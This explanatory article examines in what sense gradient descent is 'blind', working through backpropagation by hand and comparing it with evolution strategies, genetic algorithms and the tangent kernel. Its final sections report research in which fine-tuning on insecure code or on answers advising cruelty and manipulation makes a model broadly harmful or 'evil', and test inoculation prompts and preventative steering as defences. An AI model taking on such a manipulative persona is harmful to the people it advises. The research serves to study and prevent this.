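# In what sense gradient descent is blind, given that gradients depend on a network's internal computations

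## What does a training step compute, and why is it called blind?

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a long list of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. At each training step, a computer calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the error on a few examples, then shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the error. It then repeats the process with the next examples.

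Writers on AI often describe this procedure as a blind local search. It is local because each step moves the numbers only slightly. But the calculation behind each step runs back through every intermediate quantity the network produced on the way to its output, so it is not obvious what the method is blind to. People use the word "blind" for several different shortcomings, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a single step computes, which can be worked out by hand for a tiny network.

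### Weights, activations and loss

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. The network's units sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* (2021) describes a very simple function that works well. It keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Engineers call this function ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The activation function's output is the unit's activation for the input the network is processing, and it feeds into the next layer. Most networks also add a constant called a bias to each sum, and training adjusts biases in the same way as weights.

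Weights stay the same from one input to the next unless training changes them, while activations are new for each input. The two are easy to confuse in a large model because there are so many of both. *A Full Description of an LLM* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose weights Meta has released, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. A text of 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) produces about 16.4 million activations in the first layer, which the model takes from a lookup table of about 2.1 billion weights.

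An internal representation is a pattern of activation that carries information about the input or about the network's own answer. For example, if a language model's activations for the word "right" differ depending on whether the sentence is about directions or correct answers, that difference is an internal representation of the word's meaning.

Training also needs a target and a loss. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the target, and the aim of training is to lower it. For a language model, the target is the token that came next in the text, and the loss falls as the model gives that token a higher probability.

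### A training step worked by hand

An example network has one input, one hidden unit, one output and two weights. The first weight, w1 = 0.5, connects the input, x = 2, to the hidden unit, which applies ReLU. The second, w2 = 3, connects the hidden unit to the output, whose target is 1.

The forward pass computes the output from the input. The hidden unit's sum is w1·x = 0.5 × 2 = 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the activation is h = 1. The output is w2·h = 3 × 1 = 3, which is too high by 2. The loss is half the squared error, ½ × (3 − 1)² = 2. The ½ is there for convenience. As Alasmary notes in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026), it cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square, and it does not move the minimum.

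Lowering either weight would reduce the output. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes slightly, with the others held fixed. The most direct way to find a rate is to change one weight slightly and recompute the loss. Raising w1 to 0.501 increases the loss to about 2.012, and lowering it to 0.499 reduces the loss to about 1.988. The loss changes by 0.024 when w1 changes by 0.002, which gives a rate of 12. The same experiment on w2 gives a rate of 2. Measuring on both sides of the current value, as here, often works better in practice than measuring on one side, according to notes from Stanford's CS231n course on neural networks, reposted in 2017.

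Backpropagation computes the same two numbers without any nudging. It uses the chain rule of calculus. When one quantity affects another through a series of steps, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each step. The calculation starts at the loss and works back towards the input, so it is also called the backward pass.

| Rate at which the loss changes with | Calculation | Value |
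|---|---|---|
| the output | output − target = 3 − 1 | 2 |
| the weight w2 | 2 × h = 2 × 1 | 2 |
| the activation h | 2 × w2 = 2 × 3 | 6 |
| the sum w1·x | 6 × slope of ReLU = 6 × 1 | 6 |
| the weight w1 | 6 × x = 6 × 2 | 12 |

The table shows why the loss is six times as sensitive to w1 as to w2. The input doubles a change in w1 and w2 then triples it, whereas a change in w2 is multiplied only by h, which is 1. Both gradients therefore depend on values that the forward pass used or produced, such as w2 in the gradient for w1 and the activation h in the gradient for w2.

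The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, so gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction. It multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the old weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, w2 goes from 3 to 2.98 and w1 from 0.5 to 0.38. The gradient does not determine the learning rate, which the CS231n notes describe as one of the most important and most troublesome settings in training a network. In practice, engineers average the gradients over a small batch of examples before each step. They call this method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because each batch is only a sample of the data.

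### The rule for a network of any size

The principles in the table also apply to a large network. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives the general equations. They use what Nielsen calls the error of a unit, and many other texts call its error signal. This is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's activation, though for convenience textbooks usually measure it at the weighted sum that enters the activation function. Both values are 6 in the example; they are equal because the slope of ReLU there is 1.

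With the textbook convention, two equations do most of the work. Write L for the loss, a for an activation, δ for an error signal, z for a weighted sum, σ′ for the slope of the activation function, and wⱼₖ for the weight that leads from unit k to unit j in the next layer. Then:

∂L/∂wⱼₖ = aₖ × δⱼ

δₖ = σ′(zₖ) × Σⱼ wⱼₖ δⱼ

The top line gives the gradient for a weight, which is the activation entering the weight times the error signal at the unit on the other end. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) shortens this to "gradient = error × input". For w1 that is 2 × 6, and for w2 it is 1 × 2. The bottom line carries error signals backward. A unit's signal is the sum of the next layer's signals, each weighted by its connection to the unit, multiplied by the slope of the unit's activation function. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls this the "Backpropagation Error Equation". A computer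 applies it once per layer, from the last layer to the first.

A weight leading out of a unit with an activation near zero hardly changes, because its gradient is proportional to that activation. A unit whose activation function is nearly flat at its current input passes almost no error signal back, and a ReLU unit passes back none when its input is below zero, because the function is completely flat there. A unit with no influence on the next layer receives no error signal.

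An error signal measures how much the loss would change if a unit's weighted sum changed slightly. Nielsen explains this by imagining a helpful demon that sits at one unit and adds a small amount to its weighted sum. If the loss is very sensitive to that sum, the demon can lower the loss a good deal by choosing the right sign. If the sensitivity is close to zero, the demon can do little. Every number in a gradient is likewise a sensitivity of the loss to a small change. The word "error" can mislead because an error signal doesn't show that the unit holds a false value. The hidden unit in the example has an error signal of 6, but h = 1 isn't mistaken, since the same activation would have given exactly the right output if w2 had been 1 instead of 3.

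Backpropagation matters in practice because it greatly reduces the computation needed to find a gradient. Nielsen points out that finding the gradient of a network with a million weights by nudging would take a million and one forward passes for each training example. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which take about the same amount of computation. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, nudging would require about 405 billion passes for one step. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes computing the gradient as a bottleneck for the whole field until backpropagation. Nielsen dates the idea to the 1970s, but researchers came to appreciate it through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

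### Where the charge of blindness comes from

Training takes small steps because no formula gives a neural network's best weights outright. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, does have such a formula. Alasmary explains that a neural network's weights sit inside nested nonlinear functions, so setting the gradient to zero yields equations that no algebraic formula solves. A solution would not be unique either, because swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The two-weight example has infinitely many perfect settings, since any positive w1 and w2 whose product is 0.5 give an output of 1. Gradient descent evaluates the gradient at the current weights and takes a small step, without solving for any of these settings.

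That makes it a local search, which popular explanations often introduce through guesswork. Cotra, for example, first describes local search as picking a candidate at random, trying small tweaks until one does better, and repeating. She then explains that SGD is a form of local search that calculates the most helpful tweak, because trying random ones would take too much computation with billions of weights. In her words, it is "like if you got to try every possible direction at once".

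Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the charge more sharply in the online resources to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes both gradient descent and natural selection as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". *Why does gradient descent matter?* refers to "a simple optimizer tweaking a hundred billion numbers by trial and error". Yet *Deep Differences* also correctly explains that, for every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how much better or worse the model's predictions would have been if each parameter had been slightly different. Yudkowsky and Soares give much the same account in their description of Llama. They understand the mathematics, so by "blindly" they must mean that gradient descent lacks something other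 than this information.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the "trial and error" remark while arguing that when people demand a new capability from an AI, no engineer purposely chooses the solution that training produces. The blindness in that passage is therefore at least partly the engineers'. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, refers to the "black-box trial-and-error" common in AI development. That phrase could describe the optimizer, but it applies equally well to the people who train a model, test it from the outside and try again.

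The CS231n course notes compare gradient descent to walking down a hill blindfolded, feeling the slope underfoot. The walker has good information about the ground at one spot and none about the rest of the hill. This is very different from changing numbers at random, although both could be called "blind".

### Five things "blind" might mean

At least five separate claims hide behind the word.

1. **Untargeted trial and error.** On this reading, training changes the weights without any information about which changes would help, and then keeps whatever happens to score better. The technical name for such methods is black-box search: they try changes and look only at the resulting score, without derivatives. The claim concerns how the method chooses its changes, and the comparison with evolution usually serves to support it.

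2. **Sight of outputs only.** The loss depends on the network's output and the target, and on nothing else. In the worked example only the numbers 3 and 1 enter it, and a network with w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 1 would have the same output and the same loss. Nielsen lists this dependence on outputs among the assumptions that backpropagation needs. It was there in the original paper too, where Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe adjusting weights to reduce the difference between the actual and the desired output. The charge is that training therefore pays no regard to how a network reached its answer, and this is the natural reading of "outward behavior" in Yudkowsky and Soares. The same abstract reports, however, that hidden units come to represent important features of the task, though no one specifies those features in the target.

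3. **No view beyond the next step.** The gradient holds at the current weights and for small changes around them. It contains no description of the loss farther away, and no forecast of where the next thousand steps will lead. The blindfolded walker illustrates this claim and only this one. A person could accept it completely and still hold that each single step rests on excellent information.

4. **No grasp of what an example means.** A training example enters the calculation as numbers for the input and numbers for the target. No term in the update rule stands for whether a sentence is true, whether its author was joking, or what else would follow if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that no human tells Llama what any token means, and that gradient descent alone sets the numbers the model uses for each word. They add that a person who carried out by hand all the arithmetic behind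 a single word of Llama's output would be no wiser at the end about what the model had been thinking. The backward pass is arithmetic of the same sort.

5. **No use of the model's own diagnosis.** A network may contain an internal representation that registers that its answer is wrong, or it may write out a statement of what went wrong. Either would be the model's own diagnosis. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), says that models seem most intelligent to him when they make a mistake, remark that they have been thinking about the problem the wrong way, and back up. All of that happens in context, meaning within the text the model is processing, with no change to its weights. Gradient descent during training gave the model this ability, Patel argues, but the correction itself is a different process. Karpathy, an AI researcher who was part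 of OpenAI in its early days, does not fully agree. He thinks a network learning from its context may be running something like a small gradient descent loop inside its layers, and he mentions research on networks that do linear regression this way. Their disagreement is about what goes on while the weights stand still. The charge of blindness concerns the moment when training does change the weights: it holds that the change follows the sensitivity of the loss to each weight, and that the model's recognition of its own mistake, however accurate, does not direct it. The backward pass does run through the activations in which such a recognition would sit, and that makes this charge harder to judge than the other four.

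## Is gradient descent trial and error, as evolution is?

Some researchers train neural networks by something close to trial and error, so that method can be compared with gradient descent on the same network instead of arguing from the word "blind".

### Two kinds of black-box search

One version of black-box search, which looks only at a network's score, is the evolution strategy. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune language models of up to 8 billion weights, which means training finished models further on a narrower task. Each step has four parts:

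1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Run each copy on the training questions and record its reward.
3. Rescale the 30 rewards so that their mean is zero. Copies that did better than average now have positive scores, and the rest have negative ones.
4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its score, average the results over all the copies, and add a small multiple of that average to the original weights.

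In its simplest form, a genetic algorithm makes randomly altered copies of the original. It keeps the best copy instead of averaging them, or keeps the original if no copy improves on it.

The two-weight network from the previous section shows what the averaging achieves. Its weights were w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 3, its loss was 2, and backpropagation gave a gradient of 12 for w1 and 2 for w2. In the four copies below, each weight is 0.01 higher or lower than it was.

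| Change to w1 | Change to w2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | 2.1429 |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | 1.9009 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | 2.1008 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.8628 |

If each loss gets a plus sign where w1 went up and a minus sign where it went down, the signed losses average 0.12. Dividing by 0.01, the size of the change, gives 12. The same calculation for w2 gives 2. These are the two numbers in the gradient, found without calculus. A genetic algorithm would just keep the last copy, in which both weights happen to have moved in the direction gradient descent would move them.

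### The price of doing without derivatives

Four copies were enough because they covered every combination of up and down for two weights. A model with 7 billion weights has far too many combinations to try, so an evolution strategy draws a few random directions, most of which are almost useless. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they agree. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. In a network with d weights, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d in size, as Singhal, Cheung and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to guess a gradient*. With 7 billion weights, that is about 0.00001.

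The nudging method from the previous section, known as finite differences, removes the randomness but needs about one run of the network per weight. Backpropagation takes much less computation. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so computing a whole gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

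| Method | Cost per example for 7 billion weights, in forward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | about 7 billion | every derivative, approximately |
| Evolution strategy, 30 copies | 30 | a very noisy estimate of the gradient |
| Genetic algorithm, 30 copies | 30 | the best of 30 random changes |
| Backpropagation | about 3 | every derivative |

Black-box search needs less memory than backpropagation, which has to store activations until the backward pass uses them. Singhal and colleagues cite an estimate that a graphics processor able to run a model with 30 billion weights can train one with only 2.7 billion.

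They also measured how much a guess improves when it uses the network's internals. A weight's gradient is the product of an activation and an error signal. The forward pass already supplies the activations, so they only had to guess the error signals. For the weights between two layers of 1,024 units, that means guessing 1,024 numbers instead of about a million. One of their methods guesses the error signals at the next layer and propagates that guess back through the network's actual weights and ReLUs.

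Singhal and colleagues tested this on a six-layer image classifier. Averaged over training, a random direction had a cosine similarity of 0.0003 with the true gradient. The guess that used activations and weights, which can be chosen without the image's correct label, reached 0.03. One step in the random direction reduced the loss about a millionth as much as a step of backpropagation, and one step along the informed guess reduced it about a six-hundredth as much. Knowing the network's internal state therefore helps a great deal, but most of the gradient's accuracy comes from the true error signal, which depends on the target. Networks trained with the informed guesses fell well short of backpropagation, and the gap in training accuracy grew on harder datasets.

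### Selection follows the gradient on average

Given these numbers, it is surprising that Qiu and colleagues could fine-tune billions of weights with 30 copies per step. Earlier evolution strategies used 10,000 copies or more for models with a few million weights at most. Whitelam offers a possible explanation in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (2026), and it is also the best argument for treating gradient descent and evolution as the same kind of process.

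Whitelam analyses the genetic algorithm that keeps the best copy. Any random change to the weights has one part along the gradient and another at right angles to it. If the change is small enough, only the part along the gradient affects the loss, so selection favours copies that happened to move downhill. The part at right angles is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions, so it averages out over many runs. The average step is therefore down the gradient, and its length does not depend on how steep the slope is.

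Whitelam checked this on a network with 241 weights that learned to reproduce a sine curve. The average loss over 480 runs of the genetic algorithm closely followed the loss under gradient descent, until the slope became too shallow for the size of the mutations.

A single run keeps its sideways movement, and this slows it down by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, as many as there are weights. A sideways step along a flat direction does no harm, whereas one along a sharply curved direction raises the loss. For a genetic algorithm that makes one copy at a time, Whitelam estimates that progress is slower than gradient descent by a factor of

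2π × (sum of all the eigenvalues) / (largest eigenvalue)

The fraction is called the effective rank of the Hessian. If all 7 billion directions were equally curved, it would be 7 billion and the search would be hopelessly slow. But neural networks tend to have a few sharply curved directions and many almost flat ones. Whitelam cites studies in which the k-th largest eigenvalue shrinks roughly as 1/kᵃ, with a between 0.8 and 1.3. For 7 billion weights, the formula gives a slowdown of about 2,900 when a is 0.8 and about 25 when a is 1.3. At 1.3, adding more weights makes almost no difference.

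Training can succeed despite a tiny cosine when most directions are flat. Almost all of a random step is irrelevant to the task, but movement in flat directions barely changes the loss, so the search can take steps long enough for their small useful part to matter. Whitelam calls the slowdown formula a scaling argument and not a proof, since it assumes a bowl-shaped loss with fixed curvature, which real networks need not have. Extra copies recover little of the lost speed, since going from 100 to 10,000 per generation increases the progress of each generation by only about half.

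How well random guessing works also depends on where it starts. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many weight settings close to those of a pretrained model are better at particular tasks, and that on some tasks most random changes raise accuracy. Its method makes randomly changed copies of the model in a single round, keeps the copies that score best, and takes a majority vote of their answers. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) reports that this can match standard fine-tuning methods without any backward passes. But pretraining brought the weights to this favourable region, so the result does not show that guessing could have trained the model from scratch.

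Natural selection is less like gradient descent than a genetic algorithm on a computer is. Natural selection also follows a gradient on average, but only under several assumptions. Fitness must depend on the genome in a fixed way. The genome must be a fixed list of continuous quantities, and mutations must be tiny and equally likely in every direction. Either one mutant at a time must compete with its parent, or genes must mix so freely through a larger population that every mutation eventually spreads to all its members or dies out. No real species meets these conditions. For example, DNA is a string of discrete letters, and an organism's fitness depends on competitors that are also evolving.

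Even where the assumptions hold, the result is weaker than it sounds, because if mutations favour no direction and selection compares only neighbouring points, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, and any average movement must be along it. The randomness in stochastic gradient descent also differs from that of mutation. It comes from the choice of examples in each batch, so two weights whose gradients rise and fall together from one example to the next also move together in training, while independent mutations move them separately.

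### Similar accuracy, very different weights

We can infer little about what one run does to one model from an average over many runs. Hoy, Wang and Pan looked at individual runs. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, using both an evolution strategy and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. The reward is a black box for both methods, because no derivative passes through the program that checks the answers. The comparison more or less isolates how each method turns rewards into a change in the weights.

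The tasks were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text. Each had 200 training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on separate test questions.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
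| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The evolution strategy did better than GRPO on three of the four tasks after 100 steps and on all four after 300. It used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300. Qiu and colleagues had found a much larger advantage on Countdown, for example 60.5% against 32.5% for a 3-billion-weight model, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the model and the settings. Black-box search is still a serious competitor for this kind of fine-tuning.

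Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks one after another and measured how far the weights had moved from where they started. The evolution strategy moved them 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. The two methods moved the weights in directions almost at right angles to each other, with a cosine of about 0.0001. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with fewer than 4% under the evolution strategy.

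The explanation is a random walk. Take a weight that has no effect on the task. Its gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves it alone. In an evolution strategy, each copy changes that weight at random, and the update averages these random changes using scores that have nothing to do with them. The average over 30 copies is small but not zero, so the weight moves, and at the next step it moves again in a new random direction. If every weight behaved like this, the expected total movement would be

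(distance moved)² = α² × T × d / n

where α is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and n the number of copies. With the settings that Hoy and colleagues used (α = 0.00075, n = 30 and about 4.02 billion weights), the formula gives a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. Since the formula leaves the task out entirely, nearly all of the movement must have been noise, and the part that raised accuracy was too small to notice in the total. GRPO's advantage in precision might owe something to its other settings, such as its optimizer and its shrinking learning rate, but the match with the formula concerns the evolution strategy alone.

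Hoy and colleagues also tested models at points on the straight line between the two solutions and found no serious drop in accuracy. This fits the idea that the extra movement lies in directions that are flat for the training tasks.

Directions that are flat for one task can still matter for another. After all four rounds of training, the evolution strategy had lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it by 0.8 points. The drift did not harm every ability, however. On a test of following instructions, the score rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Forgetting was more severe in a single repeat with a Llama model of 3 billion weights. Its accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as the evolution strategy trained it on the other three tasks, but rose slightly under GRPO.

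Real trial and error keeps useless changes along with useful ones because a single score covers them all. Describing gradient descent as trial and error leaves out the fact that backpropagation computes, for each weight separately, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight.

### What the evolution analogy can support

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution mainly to argue that training an AI towards a goal need not produce an AI that wants that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that evolution and AI training are equally efficient. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that the most important known difference between the two processes is an information bottleneck. Natural selection could accumulate only a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors, and all that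 information had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which then had to produce a whole brain. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly with every batch of text.

Yudkowsky and Soares infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. They suggest that genes for real friendliness were a simple way to make people who looked friendly. Gradient descent can encode huge numbers of conversational patterns, so they do not expect it to produce real friendliness in the same way.

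Some critics think the analogy matches evolution with the wrong part of AI development. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky says an evolved human has 7.5 megabytes of brain-wiring information. Several commenters reply that this information resembles the code engineers write before training starts, such as the network's architecture, the learning rule and the reward function. Gradient descent would then correspond to a person's learning during life. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that evolution was mostly designing a learning algorithm, in his answer to a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*.

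Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. He does so partly because pretraining needs far more text than any person sees, and because fine-tuning a model on one skill can ruin its performance on another. Yet he also says backpropagation is a vastly more efficient way to calculate the update that natural selection approximates. The dispute is about which two processes to compare, and the mathematics of small mutations cannot settle it.

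Another reply is that AI training is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Breeders turned wolves into dogs that mostly get along with people by choosing which traits to select, and developers similarly choose a model's data and rewards. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution had no opportunity to select against the human taste for ice cream, because ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they dislike. Developers also have a more precise tool than breeders do, because they don't have to wait for a helpful mutation.

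This reply weakens the inference from human evolution to AI, because developers have far more control over the target. It does less to answer the underlying worry that several different internal mechanisms might meet the same target. That worry applies both to dog breeding and to training, because breeders select dogs for how they behave and the loss depends only on a network's outputs. It would apply equally if training found its weight changes by trial and error instead of by calculating gradients.

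### The trial and error that remains

Gradient descent calculates a direction in which to change the weights, rather than trying out changes and keeping the ones that work. It normally takes the step without checking that the loss went down, so it lacks the safeguard of the genetic algorithm, which keeps the original when no copy improves on it.

Other parts of training do use trial and error. Engineers choose learning rates and architectures largely by running experiments. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are trials. GRPO samples several answers and makes those that earn more reward more likely, although backpropagation still computes how each weight should change. Every method in this comparison also takes repeated small steps, because a slope measured at one setting of the weights is reliable only near that setting.

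Whitelam's result also limits what we can conclude from the speed of gradient descent. If a simple genetic algorithm follows the same gradient on average, then backpropagation's main advantage is that it finds this direction with little computation and little noise. Neither method uses information that the gradient lacks.

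## How do a network's internal computations change its own update?

A small calculation shows that gradient descent can update two networks differently even when they give the same output and so have the same loss.

### The same error, two different updates

The table compares two versions of the earlier two-weight network, which has output w2·w1·x, an input of x = 1 and a target of 3. All the values are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.

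| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w1, w2) | (1, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Weights after one step at rate 0.01 | (0.96, 3.99) | (1.98, 1.98) |
| New output | 3.83 | 3.92 |

Both outputs are too high by 1, but the gradients also depend on w2 and the hidden activation, which differ between the networks. The updates therefore differ, and network A's output moves about twice as far as network B's.

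Before the step, both networks multiply every positive input by 4, so their outputs on those inputs are identical. Yet the same training example changes them by different amounts. This is because the loss depends on a network only through its outputs, while the update also depends on how the network computes them.

### The tangent kernel

We can predict how far each output moves by multiplying the learning rate, the error, and the sum of the squared rates at which the output changes with each weight. These rates are the gradient of the output, not the gradient of the loss. They are 4 and 1 for network A and 2 and 2 for network B, which match the table because the error happens to be 1. The sums of squares are 4² + 1² = 17 for A and 2² + 2² = 8 for B. Multiplying by the learning rate and the error gives 0.17 and 0.08, the distances the two outputs moved.

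The same calculation works for two different inputs. If the network trains on input x, its output on another input x′ changes by approximately

−(learning rate) × K(x′, x) × (error on x)

K, the tangent kernel, is a sum over all the weights. Each term is the output's rate of change with one weight on x, multiplied by the corresponding rate on x′. According to *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, a 2025 paper on choosing training data, a high value means the two inputs push the model in similar directions. If the value is zero, a small step on x does not change the output on x′.

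Two slightly larger networks show how the kernel determines how much training on one input changes the output on another. Each network has two inputs and computes 4 times their sum. The first sends both inputs through one shared hidden unit, and the second gives each input its own hidden unit. All the weights are 2. We train both networks on the input (1, 0), again with a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, and check whether their outputs on (0, 1) change.

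| | Shared hidden unit | Separate hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Output on (1, 0) after the step | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Output on (0, 1) after the step | 3.96 | 4 |

Half of the lesson carries over in the shared network, because both inputs use the weight leading out of the shared unit, while none carries over in the other network. In general, each layer's contribution to the kernel is the overlap between the activations entering it on the two inputs, multiplied by the overlap between the sensitivities that backpropagation passes back to it. So a lesson spreads between two inputs if the network represents them with the same units and uses those units in similar ways.

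Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and showed that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In real networks it changes, because training alters the activations and weights that determine it, though perhaps not much in relative terms. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that experiments on fine-tuning language models found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable.

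Those experiments come from Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, who study how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. A language model's output layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives Ren and Sutherland's formula for a single token:

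change in log-probabilities on x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the error on the training example, the gap between the model's probabilities and the target y. K is the tangent kernel, now a table with a row and a column for every token, and A converts changes in the logits into changes in log-probabilities. A researcher can therefore change what a model learns from a fixed answer by changing how wrong the model is about that answer or how much the training prompt overlaps with other prompts inside the network, and using a different prompt changes both.

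### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt and kept the answers fixed. They took short math questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned to do both from these examples, and also did so in unrelated conversations.

Tan and colleagues then repeated the training with exactly the same answers, but added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. It read "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction for testing, the model replied in English but still often used capitals. After training with an instruction to capitalise instead, the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

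In a second experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any instruction, the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish half included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to answer in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model instructed to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so the error on those words is small and they contribute little to the update. The capital letters are still unexpected, so they produce most of the update.

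Tan and colleagues used placebo prompts to test a simpler explanation, that the model ties its new habits to whatever prompt was present in training and drops them when the prompt is removed. They trained on insecure code, which tends to make models broadly harmful and not just careless about security. Two prompts greatly reduced this side effect. One described the assistant as malicious and evil, and the other mentioned that its code often contains a subtle error. A third prompt, almost identical to the second but with no mention of errors, did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

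The best evidence that the network's internal state matters comes from an experiment in which Tan and colleagues taught a model an association. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to answer in capitals after the prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers, with one of these sentences as the prompt. "You are Bob." suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but such prompts had no effect when the first stage was skipped. The second-stage training data used the same words in both cases, and only the model's weights, and hence its response to the name, differed.

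The result for Alice was weaker. Her prompt shifted learning in the expected direction but didn't fully separate the two habits, and Tan and colleagues don't know why. The Spanish instruction also had the side effect of making GPT-4.1, but not Qwen, learn capitals less well. Some prompts can still bring out an inoculated trait at test time, so the model has learned something about the trait but expresses it in fewer contexts.

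### Measuring the push towards a trait

These experiments infer a change in the gradient from a change in behaviour. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers that recommend cruelty and manipulation, such as advice to isolate people and make them doubt their own sanity. This training gives the model what they call an "evil" persona.

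The measurement had three steps:

1. Record the model's activations at layer 20 on evil answers and on harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and adding it to the model's activations makes its answers more evil.
2. Run the untrained model on the evil training data and compute the error signals at layer 20. Reverse their sign, since gradient descent moves against the gradient.
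3. Compute the cosine between this push and the evil direction. A positive cosine means that the data pushes the activations towards the trait, and a negative one means that it pushes them away.

Grant and colleagues compared ordinary training with two defences, inoculation and preventative steering. Inoculation used three prompts that ask for evil behaviour. Preventative steering added the evil direction to the activations at layer 20 only during training. An automated judge scored the trained models from 0 to 100.

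| During training | Cosine with the evil direction | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | about 87 |
| Inoculation prompts | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The cosines are tiny because the push can point in thousands of other directions. But they are averages over many tokens, and the average along a random direction was close to zero, so they are still meaningful.

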